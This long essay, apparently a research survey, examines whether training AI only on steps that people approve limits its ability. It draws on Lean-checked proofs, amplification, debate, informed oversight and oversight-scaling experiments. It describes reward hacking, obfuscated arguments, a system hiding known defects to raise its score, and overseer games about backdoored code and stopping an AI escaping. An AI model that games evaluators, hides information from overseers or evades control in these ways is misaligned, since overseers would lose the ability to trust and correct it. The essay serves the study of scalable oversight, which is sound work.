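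If developers gave a model one point for every line that Lean accepts and no reward for finishing a proof, a true but pointless lemma would score as highly as one the proof needs. Training would then reward the model for writing 17 million lines without ever finishing the proof. This is the same problem as the aircraft designer's with the 1,000 emails. For the model to learn to find proofs, the evaluator would also have to judge whether a lemma is promising, and the experts' reaction to the long chain of theta lifts suggests that they would sometimes get this badly wrong.

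Lean is much more useful for checking finished proofs. Rewarding a model for a complete proof of a fixed statement is outcome supervision, and it is about as safe from reward hacking as a reward can be, because the model could cheat only through a flaw in the statement or the checking software. There is very little reason to suspect a hack when a proof uses a strange strategy, since a proof that passes the check is valid however strange it looks.

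The size of the step also matters. Under Karnofsky's looser version of process supervision, auditors judge only the finished proposal. If that is a lemma with its proof, Lean can check the proof, and people need to judge only whether the lemma is worth having. The system isn't penalized for the false starts that came before it, even if there were thousands. If the step is each line of the model's private reasoning, auditors can mark down every false start, including those that help produce, a month later, a proof whose every line they would accept.

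We can't tell from these proofs which kind of reward produced the ability. The models had learned from enormous amounts of human mathematics before their training with rewards began. OpenAI has also said little about how it obtained its own results. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, notes that the company hasn't disclosed how much computing the work took, what it asked the model to do or how much people steered it.

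### New combinations of old ideas

Six weeks before Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in one day. One was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Under it, the number of primes up to x can differ from the estimate by roughly x^θ for some fixed θ below 1, while the full hypothesis requires θ to be ½.

Number theorists have worked through this proof and reacted quite differently. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had long expected any proof to need new concepts, but this one connects existing ones. Alexander Dunn, who helped develop some of the techniques it relies on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

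Nobody had proposed this step before, but people who knew the field could see the sense in it once someone did. It is less certain that they would have seen it in advance, since they studied the proof after OpenAI had announced that it worked. Still, they already used each of the ingredients, so an evaluator with their knowledge would have had a fair chance of rewarding the attempt.

Maksym Radziwiłł, another of the specialists, told Quanta Magazine that the vast majority of the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker version. If he is right, most of the practical value came from a proof built from recognisable parts, before the baffling proof arrived. The third premise requires the opposite pattern, in which recognisable methods stop working early and most of the value lies beyond their reach. One pair of results can't establish how often that happens, and many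 mathematicians would say that the full hypothesis was the main goal.

On 24 November OpenAI released solutions to two more famous problems, both about optimisation. One concerns polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. In a cube, which has six faces and three dimensions, the furthest corners are three edges apart. Warren Hirsch asked in 1957 whether this distance could ever exceed the number of faces minus the number of dimensions in any polytope. Francisco Santos found in 2010 that it could, by about 5 per cent. OpenAI's model disproved a weaker claim that was still open, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says that the distance is at most some fixed polynomial in the numbers of faces and dimensions.

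The conjecture matters because of the simplex method, a standard way of solving optimisation problems that moves from corner to corner along the edges. If the shortest route is sometimes enormously long, the textbook form of the method can't always be fast.

The model's other result is an efficient algorithm for linear programming, the task of finding the best value of a quantity under linear constraints, such as finding the cheapest diet that provides enough of each nutrient. Earlier methods that were guaranteed to be efficient could need more arithmetic operations as the number of digits in the data grew, but this algorithm does not.

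Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that researchers had disagreed about whether the conjecture was true and that most would not have bet either way. She hadn't looked at the disproof but believed it because it came with a Lean certificate. She thinks its practical importance is limited because the smallest polytope it constructs has about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions (a figure she got from an AI), and because real software doesn't follow the textbook method. She and her colleagues had already proved that the simplex method runs fast if it slightly perturbs the constraints, a trick programmers use in practice.

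OpenAI's model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture and proved the sunflower conjecture in the same release. Kalai had led an open online collaboration on each problem, the one on the Hirsch conjecture in 2010, but neither found an answer. This shows how hard it was for people to produce these proofs, but it is little evidence of whether they could recognise a good step in one. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports that experts were discussing the optimisation results by email and that a colleague was planning an online seminar to study them. The disproof is 57 pages long, short enough for a determined reader to work through.

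### How much understanding is worth

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three AI-assisted results, all public by 20 November, by how thoroughly people have digested them. The first, about the equations for an idealised fluid, has a proof that people can read. The second, about a more realistic fluid, has a paper that still needs to be written up properly, but its strategy is broadly clear and follows a route that experts expected. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is the least digested of the three.

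The order reflects how much explaining people have done so far, so it may change. By 22 November Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the central estimate to thirteen statements in classical language, but it does not yet prove any of them outright and relies on the Lean code for the rest. It may turn into an ordinary proof that a graduate student could learn. That would show that people can follow the steps once someone has explained them, and a patient evaluator would need the same kind of explanation.

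The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight, so an unread proof achieves little. On this view, the third premise fails in mathematics almost by definition, because steps that nobody can follow can't be what makes a proof valuable.

A mathematical result seems useful even if nobody understands why it is true. Yates points out that mathematicians have proved hundreds of theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". A proof of the hypothesis would let them drop the "if" from all of these, whether or not anyone understood it. An engineer who relies on one of the theorems needs it to be true. De Toffoli and Duede are right that a proof nobody understands lacks much of what mathematicians want from a proof, and training only on steps people can endorse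 would lose less of what they want than it would lose in true results. In most other fields, explanation matters less. Few patients would turn down a cure because their doctor couldn't explain it, if they had good reason to think it worked.

### Where no such checker exists

Lean satisfies that proviso in mathematics. It can substitute for understanding because mathematicians can state exactly what they want and have complete rules for reaching it. Few other tasks meet both conditions.

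Software partly meets these conditions. A programmer can prove that a sorting program always returns its list in order. But if that is the only requirement, a program that always returns an empty list will pass, since an empty list is never out of order. Someone has to notice that the output must also contain the original items. The full specification for sorting takes two lines, but nobody knows how to write one for a program that gives good medical advice.

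The aircraft designer and the glue company have nothing like Lean to check an AI's recommendations, so the success of strange proofs gives their evaluators no reason to accept strange recommendations. Even within mathematics, mathematicians can't use Lean to judge which questions are worth asking or whether a new definition will be fruitful.

*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the October release, repeats OpenAI's warning that even some theorems have no Lean version, and that some of those could have problems.

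A Lean proof can also lead people to trust a written argument that Lean never checked. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on the result about fluids that OpenAI had announced earlier in the autumn, which came with both a written proof and a Lean proof. They found that the two proofs don't correspond. The theorem still holds, because Lean checked a proof of it, but a reader who studied the written proof to understand the theorem would be studying a different argument from the one Lean checked. An evaluator who approved the written steps because of the Lean proof would also be confusing the two arguments.

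Without a formal version, checking a proof depends on its readers. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Masullo had worked without AI, and an expert had been reading the draft for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people using AI models had written to Vakil about problems in it.

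## Amplified evaluation: how help could raise the ceiling

The readers who found problems in Masullo's 940-page draft within hours had help from AI models. Someone judging an AI's steps could have similar help. The second premise of the ceiling argument, that some good steps would not get a good rating, would then apply to fewer steps. Farquhar and colleagues allow approval to draw on a large forecasting exercise, or on thousands of hours of research into a single action, as long as nobody waits to see the action's actual results.

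The idea is older than MONA. In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described approval-directed agents, which estimate how highly their overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then take the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano wrote from the start that the agent's decisions would be limited by whichever was less able, the agent or the overseer. In chess, for example, the agent would play the moves its overseer thought were good.

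His answer was to improve the overseer along with the agent. A person would first rate a simple agent, then use that agent's help to rate a better one, and so on. The person would have to recognise a better overseer when offered one, but would not have to foresee where the process would lead.

### One round of amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned this into a training method called iterated amplification. Its example is a choice between two designs for a city's public transport. An AI that copied people's judgements would copy their mistakes, and one that learned from results would have to wait about ten years for each new piece of data.

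Call the person H and the current AI X. In outline, one round goes like this:

1. H takes the question of which design is better and splits it into smaller ones, such as which would cost more to build and which would break down more often.
2. Copies of X answer the smaller questions.
3. H weighs the answers and decides. This involves values as well as facts, for example how much public money a shorter wait is worth.
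4. X learns to predict, in one go, the decision that H and the copies reached together.

The model X can now do alone roughly what the human H and several copies of the old X did together. In the next round, H works with copies of the improved X, which can handle harder questions. In the first round, X answers at random, so H is effectively working alone.

One of the team's test tasks shows how quickly this can extend what H can judge. Imagine shuffling 64 cards in exactly the same way again and again. H can look up where one shuffle sends a card, and wants to know where the card will be after many. H asks X where the card goes after k shuffles, then where a card in that place goes after k more:

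σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

Here x is the card's starting position and σ is one shuffle. If the number of shuffles is odd, H adds one more shuffle at the end. If each round fully succeeds, X can handle up to three shuffles after the first round, up to seven after the second and up to 63 after the fifth, even though H only ever combines a few answers.

Mistakes can build up in the same way. Suppose X gets 99 per cent of answers right at one level, and each question at higher levels needs two answers from the level below. If the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, accuracy falls to 98 per cent at the next level and about 85 per cent three levels after that.

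A hand-written program stood in for H in these experiments, so they don't show whether people can split up real problems, as Christiano and colleagues point out. The team thinks people often can, since organisations regularly outperform individuals. Even if ten copies of X working together do only 10 per cent better than one, X can still learn from them.

In the experiments, X imitated the team's answers, but the researchers expect that in many important uses the team would instead supply a reward, acting as the evaluator in step-only training. For instance, before scoring the email about tempering, the aircraft engineer could ask copies of the AI which joints were close to their limits and what a hotter furnace would do to the bolts.

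### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) describes a working example of the same cycle in the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Its network learned to match the choices of its own 1,600-step search, and the better network then improved the next search. In iterated amplification, a person consulting many copies of X takes the place of the search.

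AlphaGo Zero's rise from random moves to superhuman play suggests that a permanent ceiling can be avoided. But every simulated game of Go has a winner, even if both players choose badly, and this ties the program's evaluations to actual results. H lacks this advantage. When a commenter raised the difference, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was better grounded in this sense.

H has no similar signal for which transport plan is better. If H and all the copies of X share a false belief about commuters, further rounds will pass it on. The lack of an outside signal is also part of what makes the method appealing for safety, because X has no measured result to tamper with. Christiano warns that a powerful search for a simple real-world goal would not keep an AI doing what people want, but he hopes that letting a well-intentioned AI think for longer would.

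### Two systems and a judge

A person can also get help from two AI systems that disagree. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum debate in which each system gives an answer, then the two take turns making short statements. A person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. If the question is what an agent should do next, each system can argue for a different step. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

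Irving and colleagues use Go to show how a weak judge could evaluate a much stronger player's moves. Nobody can assess a move by AlphaZero directly without being roughly as strong as AlphaZero. But a second copy of the program can show the best reply, the first copy can answer it, and they can continue until the game is over. A novice can then check that both sides followed the rules and count the score.

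A novice asked to approve move 37 could have watched two copies of a strong program play on from it, then from a more ordinary move, and compared the results. This would have given the novice evidence but not proof, because a move's value depends on every possible continuation. The novice also wouldn't have learned why the move was good. Irving and colleagues note that an amateur can see who won a game and still have no idea which moves were mistakes. If KataGo is right that Black had other moves about as good, the comparison might not have favoured move 37.

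Outside board games, an argument has to replace the line of play as the way to justify a move. Suppose one system, Alice, wants to ask the bolt supplier about the width of the thread, and another, Bob, wants to ask about tempering. Bob says that a joint in the wing is close to its limit, and Alice denies it. Bob points to a load calculation from six weeks earlier, so the engineer has to check only that calculation.

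Debate offers an answer to Byrnes, who argued that the evaluator must be able to pick the one useful email out of 1,000. In a debate, the engineer only has to compare two. If Alice proposes anything less than the best email, Bob can win by proposing a better one, so Alice's best strategy is to propose the best email at the start. Irving and colleagues make the same point about choosing a holiday destination, and add that amplification would need more levels as the number of options grew. Comparing 1,000 emails in pairs would take about ten levels. Debate needs only two proposals, but it works only if the systems know which email is best and can reduce the reason to something the engineer can check.

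### What the mathematics assumes

Irving and colleagues use classes of problems from computer science to describe what a judge can handle. Their judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the judge only approves or rejects finished answers, it can handle problems whose solutions are easy to check, however hard they are to find, such as sudoku. If two systems debate in front of it for a polynomial number of turns, it can handle every problem in the class PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with a polynomial amount of memory, though it may need exponential time. They include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

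Counting primes shows how this is possible. There are 78,498 primes up to a million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and since the two counts must add up to her total, at least one of them is wrong too. Bob picks out a wrong half, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 splits they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge catches an error of one in a count over a million numbers by doing some addition and testing one number.

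In principle, then, the judge's ability need not limit which steps can earn approval. But the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge's rule for the final check never fails. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and expect real systems to fall well short of it.

Later work makes the debaters more realistic. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that an honest debater in the original scheme might have to simulate an exponential number of steps. They designed debates that an honest debater can win using a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people could check. For a large change to a program, they would have to document how and why every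 piece of the code works.

A debate is much shorter if it goes into detail only where the two sides disagree, but this exposes it to the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts so difficult that nobody can find the false one, even if both sides know it exists.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one side, the prover, splits a claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. The prover must then pick a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If the prover has hidden a flaw that neither side can find, the estimator can give every part a low probability, and the prover can't show that any of these probabilities is unreasonable. According to the main theorem, which the team corrected in a 2026 revision, an honest estimator wins on average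 with about as much computing as its dishonest opponent.

The guarantee for an honest prover holds only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't change the conclusion much. Suppose an argument is right only if 100 independent claims are all true. If each claim has a 99.9 per cent chance of being true, the argument has about a 90 per cent chance of being right. At 98 per cent each, that falls to about 13 per cent. People can rarely judge claims finely enough to tell 99.9 per cent from 98 per cent.

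The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety. It also makes the ceiling precise, since the method can approve a brilliant step if at least one stable argument supports it, but not if the only argument is a long, unstable chain of reasoning.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a simpler method with the stronger guarantee that honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. The method covers exactly the same class of stable problems, so it would make approval more reliable without extending it to delicate arguments.

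All of these guarantees are about strategies that exist, but training might not find those strategies. Perfect play in Go exists, for example, but no program has reached it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theory should centre on learning, while acknowledging that it is tempting to read the PSPACE result as a description of what people could supervise.

### Knowledge that doesn't come apart

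Amplification and debate both need questions that can be broken into smaller ones. Christiano asks in *Towards formalizing universality* whether a large enough team of people could carry out any reasoning that works, or whether some of it is fundamentally beyond human understanding. If some is, more help of the same kind won't let the evaluator judge it.

Even ordinary judgement can be hard to examine through debate. A doctor may combine a dozen weak signs into one confident diagnosis, while a debate follows a single line of argument. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater summarise all the evidence, with a level of confidence for each point, and that the other attack whichever point is overstated. They say this works perfectly when the points can be added up, but may not when they interact.

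Some tacit knowledge is easier to argue about than to explain. Recognising a cat is tacit knowledge, like Polanyi's example of recognising a face. In a game the team built, two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and try to convince a judge who can't see it. The honest player might say that the middle of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. If the liar says it is a blade of grass, the honest player can ask why there is no green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each player can also reveal one pixel. The players only have to point to evidence that the other side can't explain away, without explaining how people recognise cats. When the team played informally, lying was extremely difficult.

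An experienced nurse's feeling that a baby is ill might be tested in the same way. One system could argue that the baby is ill and another that it is well, each pointing to details of the baby's colour or breathing that a doctor could check.

Evaluators can also turn a vague feeling into a demand for evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that programmers reviewing code often can't find a bug but can tell from the structure where bugs are likely. In their scheme, the estimator can express this as a low probability, and the prover then has to supply convincing tests. This works for code because tests are quick to run. A hunch about a merger may have no visible signs or quick test to support it, so the evaluator would probably have to give it a low score.

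The system in training, X, can still develop its own intuition. Christiano and colleagues stress that X learns only from the team's final answer and may reach it in a completely different way, such as by using rules of thumb that treat the problem as a whole.

### Knowing what the system knows

An evaluator who is more capable than the system can still misjudge its work if the system has seen something the evaluator hasn't. Suppose a junior surveyor inspects a house and finds damp behind a wardrobe, and a senior colleague grades the written report. The senior surveyor may be better at every part of the job, but hasn't seen behind the wardrobe. A report that leaves out the damp will look just as good to them as one that mentions it, and may look better if it helps the sale go through.

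Christiano calls this the informed oversight problem. An online statement of it, *Informed oversight*, compares the evaluator's score for a piece of work, B(y), with the work's true value, U(y). Rewarding the score is as good as rewarding the value if the system can't predict any difference between them:

E[B(y) − U(y)] = 0 for every y it might produce

E is the average over what the system knows. The junior surveyor knows that a report that leaves out the damp would score more than it is worth, so the condition fails. The condition can easily fail even when the evaluator is smarter than the system.

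Training may reward a dangerous step if the system knows about the danger and the evaluator doesn't. It also gives the system no reason to use its knowledge of a benefit that the evaluator doesn't know about, so performance suffers. Byrnes's laser safety standard is an example of this second problem, because only the AI knows whether it needs the document.

Amplification should help because the evaluator's assistants are copies of the system and share most of its knowledge. But H still has to ask the right question, and the copy has to answer it honestly. Debate adds a reason to mention the damp, since an opponent who had also seen it could win by pointing it out. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activity. They say this would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though perhaps not to refute in front of a judge.

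In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders proposes a different remedy: a heavy penalty on the rare occasions when bad behaviour is caught. If a check catches hidden damp only once in 1,000 reports and hiding it gains 2 points, any penalty above 2,000 points makes hiding it lose points on average. But the penalty doesn't reward good steps that the evaluator can't recognise, and it could discourage unusual ones. If the check wrongly flags an odd but honest report once in 10,000 times, a 2,000-point penalty lowers that report's average reward by 0.2 points, which might be enough to make a duller report score better.

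### The price of a verdict

Byrnes doubted that thorough evaluation would be practical, because it could amount to redoing much of the project. A commenter on the post by Farquhar and colleagues sketched how debate might be used to judge an AI that operates a computer. The AI would take a trillion small actions of about ten tokens each (a token is a short piece of text), and three models would spend 10,000 tokens debating each action, so judging would take 1,000 times as much text as acting.

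One of the researchers replied that he would let the AI take perhaps 100 of these actions per step. If the debates stayed the same length, judging would then take only ten times as much text. He also thought an ordinary human or AI overseer would be enough for an agent this simple. Larger steps take less work to supervise but leave more room for hacks within a step.

Human attention may be the scarcer resource, and here the theory is encouraging. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little of a debate the judge has to read. One side writes out an entire computation and the other points to a single alleged error, so the judge only has to find that place and check it. For a computation with s elementary operations, this takes at most

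log₂(s) + 3

binary digits. That is 23 digits for about a million operations, and doubling the size of the computation adds just one more. The result assumes all-powerful debaters and an agreed rule for every operation. The engineer who has to check one load calculation may need a day to find out what the symbols refer to.

Amplification and debate also let a trained model replace people in most cases, with the same risk of blind spots as a step verifier. Most of the work happens during training, because the finished system can answer without a debate.

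Byrnes is therefore right that someone has to redo the thinking behind a disputed step, but AI systems could do most of that thinking. His objection remains strong where a dispute depends on understanding the whole design. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate 100 statements long before a judge who can follow only three at a time. In theory such a judge can still reach the right verdict, but they suspect real people would make more mistakes.

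### Approval that nobody fully understands

Farquhar and colleagues allow prediction markets as one source of approval. A commenter objected that a market might back a strategy that no single trader understood, since each trader could know just one relevant fact. One of the researchers agreed that if a market were the evaluator, it would no longer be accurate to say that individual people understood the strategy.

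Similarly, after many rounds of amplification, X approximates the judgement of a very large team of copies of H, each of whom has seen only a small part of the problem. Christiano recognised in 2014 that an agent built from approved parts might make decisions too subtle for its overseer to follow. He considered this an advantage, and it has to be one if amplification is to raise the ceiling.

Whether people have still endorsed such a step depends on what they could find out if they doubted it. In a debate, the judge understands the deciding point and could ask the systems to argue about any other. A market gives people a price but not the traders' reasons for it. People often accept the kind of endorsement a debate allows. For example, a patient may agree to an operation planned by a surgeon, an anaesthetist and a radiologist, none of whom could do the others' jobs, because each can answer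 questions about their own part.

The safety case for step-only training depends on the evaluator refusing steps that people would reject if they understood them. Debate can provide such an evaluator if systems win by exposing bad plans. A market's approval offers much less protection, because traders can bet on a fraud's success without exposing it.

Extra thinking can also move a verdict further from what the person wants. Christiano worried that someone who deliberated for a very long time might end up with different priorities, and he thought a few hours was much less risky. After a thousand years of simulated reflection, an evaluator might recognise many more good steps but no longer share the values of the person who started the process.

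Developers could instead leave some of the ceiling in place. Another contributor to the discussion of MONA suggested telling human raters to mark down any leap they can't follow, even a correct one, and to prefer a series of smaller steps that reaches the same conclusion. This only makes the reasoning longer when such steps exist, but the system loses any conclusion that can't be reached that way.

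## Tests of AI-assisted evaluation

The theorems about debate assume that both sides play perfectly and that the judge never gets the final check wrong. Experiments show how real judges do. The earliest experiments tested a simpler kind of help, in which a model lists possible faults in a piece of work and a person decides which are real. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to criticise code. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that weren't there. People working with the model made fewer false reports than the model did alone.

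Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debates in which two models argued over questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without one. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker models as judges. Debate again helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information.

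A judge who hasn't read the story lacks facts that a debater can supply by quoting the right line. The professionals who watched move 37 could see the whole board but couldn't tell how good the position was. These experiments give much less reason to think that debate would have helped them judge it.

### A verifier for the verifier

Many step verifiers give only a score, but others write out their reasoning first, which seems to help. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, judged olympiad solutions better than the verifiers that Zhang and colleagues had trained for that task.

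In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge whole proofs without a reference solution. The verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has small errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its scores were to theirs.

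This left a loophole. The verifier could give a bad proof the right score for a made-up reason. The team therefore trained a second verifier, using mathematicians' ratings of the first one's analyses, to check whether the reported problems were real and justified the score. Leaving out a term for correct formatting, the first verifier's reward became

(1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s′ is the verifier's score for the proof, s is the mathematicians' score, and m is the second verifier's rating of the analysis, from 0 to 1. If the verifier correctly scores a flawed proof 0 but invents the flaw, m can be 0, in which case the verifier gets no reward.

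The extra check raised the average rating of the analyses, which explain the proof scores, from 0.85 to 0.96, though the second verifier supplied those ratings itself. The proof scores became no more accurate.

Better reasons became useful once the model that wrote the proofs had improved and its mistakes were harder to find. The team then had the verifier read each proof many times. A verifier that notices a subtle gap in only one reading out of ten will almost certainly notice it at least once in 64 readings. But if it also invents a fault in one reading out of ten, it will almost certainly object to every correct proof. The second verifier can filter out the invented faults. A proof received a low score only if enough objections survived this filter, and full marks only if none did. The team discarded the doubtful cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this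 procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and quality checks showed that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

Repeated reading can't reveal a gap that the verifier never notices, so a consistent blind spot would survive all 64 readings.

The model that wrote the proofs learned mainly from the verifier's scores. It then attempted the problems from the 2024 Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. For each problem, it worked on up to 64 candidate proofs at a time and revised them for up to 16 rounds. Human experts gave its best proofs 118 points out of 120, and the highest human score in the competition was 90.

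So training with a judge that has no answer key can produce a system that outperforms every contestant. This is strong evidence that training on judgements can take a system past the level of the people who do the task. However, the verifier judged only finished proofs, which makes the whole proof a single step. An evaluator scoring the first line of an unfinished proof would need to predict where the proof was going, and the experiment didn't test that kind of prediction.

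The marking scheme also takes half a mark off a correct proof that leaves out details. This encourages the model to explain steps it might otherwise skip. Doing so is usually possible in a competition because every problem has a fairly short solution that people can follow.

### When the evaluator falls behind

The verifier and the proof writer were closely matched, since the team started each round's proof writer from a copy of the verifier. But the ceiling objection concerns evaluators weaker than the systems they judge. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as the gap in strength grows. They had language models of different strengths play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent.

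They rated the players with Elo, the rating system used in chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent therefore wins about 9 per cent of the time. The team compared these ratings with a measure of each model's general ability, to find out how much better a more capable model does in each role.

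They then used the results to estimate how well *nested oversight* would work. In this scheme, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one, and so on up to the target system. The table gives the estimated chance of success when the first overseer is 400 points behind the target in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
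|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Adding intermediate overseers narrows the gap at each stage, but every stage has to succeed. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game over an equally capable opponent, and extra ability helps both equally. The overseer would then succeed half the time against a target 400 points stronger in a single stage. With two stages, each would succeed 76 per cent of the time, and both would succeed 58 per cent of the time. With four, each would succeed 85 per cent of the time, but all four would succeed 52 per cent of the time.

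Debate did best partly because more capable judges were better at finding the truth, while making the debaters more capable didn't help them fool the judge. That is encouraging, but a judge choosing between two sides at random would be right about half the time, so 51.7 per cent is much less impressive than it looks beside the other figures. All the judges were models, and the questions had known answers.

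In the programming game, more capable attackers won more often because they were more likely to write a flaw that worked. Once an attacker had a working flaw, its general ability made no difference to whether the overseer noticed. So a gap in general ability doesn't necessarily make the work correspondingly harder to judge.

Three of the games mainly test whether an overseer can catch bad behaviour. In the wargame, an overseer that refused the AI's every request might prevent every escape, but it would also reject every good idea. How much this kind of training limits an AI depends on how often the evaluator rejects good ideas.

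### Deception chess

Deception chess, an informal test by a few amateur chess players, comes closer to testing the limit. A weak player, advised by three stronger players, played against a chess program. One adviser was honest and the other two wanted the weak player to lose, but the weak player didn't know which was which.

The weak player won the first game, with advisers rated roughly 700 points higher. During the game, the honest adviser recommended an aggressive queen move, and a dishonest one argued that it was a trap and suggested a quieter move. The player trusted the dishonest adviser, and a chess program later showed that the quieter move was best. Afterwards, the player thought there was a 70 per cent chance that this adviser was the honest one.

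Near the end of the game, the honest adviser recommended pushing a pawn, a sacrifice meant to lead to an easily won ending. Everyone was suspicious of it, and the player chose another move. If the adviser was right, the player rejected a good step because it looked strange and was hard to check, which is a small example of how requiring people's endorsement can limit an AI. The player still won, as AlphaGo probably would have without move 37.

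The honest adviser later wondered whether recommending less suspicious-looking moves would have been better. An AI that learned from the player's approval would face the same pressure and might stop suggesting sacrifices even when they were the best moves.

In the second game, the weak player was new to chess, and the advisers were rated about 1,900. The player lost after using a knight to capture a rook, which let the opponent take the queen. The honest adviser had warned that this was a terrible mistake, but the player was short of time and took the rook immediately. The advisers found it hard to discuss anything more than a move or two ahead, so they argued mostly from general principles, and a beginner has little chance of telling when a sensible principle doesn't apply.

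Two games are too few to show how often advice helps. The second player also had trouble with chess notation and thought that only one adviser was lying. Still, the results fit the idea that advice becomes less useful as the gap in skill grows, because the judge can check less of what the advisers say.

### Judging research before anyone does it

An evaluator of AI research would have to score a proposal before anyone carried it out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models do this for AI safety research.

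Ten safety researchers read short proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 and scored each from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart. A model gets a pair right if it prefers the same proposal as that researcher. Other researchers agreed with that researcher an estimated 77 per cent of the time, while the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, did so 60 per cent of the time.

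Someone tossing a coin for each of the 92 pairs would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, so Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from chance, and the other 18 models did no better than chance. General ability seemed to make little difference. Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 56 per cent, while the much more capable Opus 5 scored 51.

More thinking helped Fable 5, which scored only 48 per cent when it reasoned briefly. None of the other models Baig and colleagues tested this way improved consistently.

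Each proposal answered a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test hadn't covered. The models often focused on how well a proposal answered its question, although they were instructed not to. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 percentage points. An evaluator with this habit could mark down a researcher who noticed that a different question was more important.

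The models also gave novelty too little weight. Baig and colleagues separately asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel. The models' answers correlated moderately with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but had little or no positive correlation with the models' own preferences (−0.22 to 0.12). The models could apparently identify the newer ideas but, unlike the researchers, didn't tend to prefer them. These are only correlations in a small data set. Still, if a model like this replaced the researchers as evaluator, training would lose some original ideas that people would have endorsed. Telling the evaluator to give novelty more weight might recover some of them.

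### How much the experts agreed

The researchers also found the task hard. On first reading, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues report that agreement rose to 68 per cent after discussion, counting only strongly confident judgements. Requiring a gap of at least two points raised it further.

Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 53 per cent before discussion and 49 per cent after, across all levels of confidence. It reached 68 per cent only for the judgements researchers still felt strongly confident about, fewer than a fifth of the total. Discussion may have helped the researchers most by showing them which of their opinions to trust. An evaluator could likewise give a strong reward only when it remains confident after hearing objections, though most proposals would then get little feedback.

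Experts can know something useful even when their agreement is low. Suppose two researchers each pick the better proposal 62 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on only about 53 per cent of pairs, but a majority vote among 25 such researchers would be right about nine times in ten. A model trained on many of their judgements combined could therefore learn something useful.

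This depends on the mistakes being independent. In the study, averaging a researcher's first score with a partner's didn't improve agreement with other researchers. If all ten researchers undervalued the same kind of idea, they would agree with one another and still be wrong.

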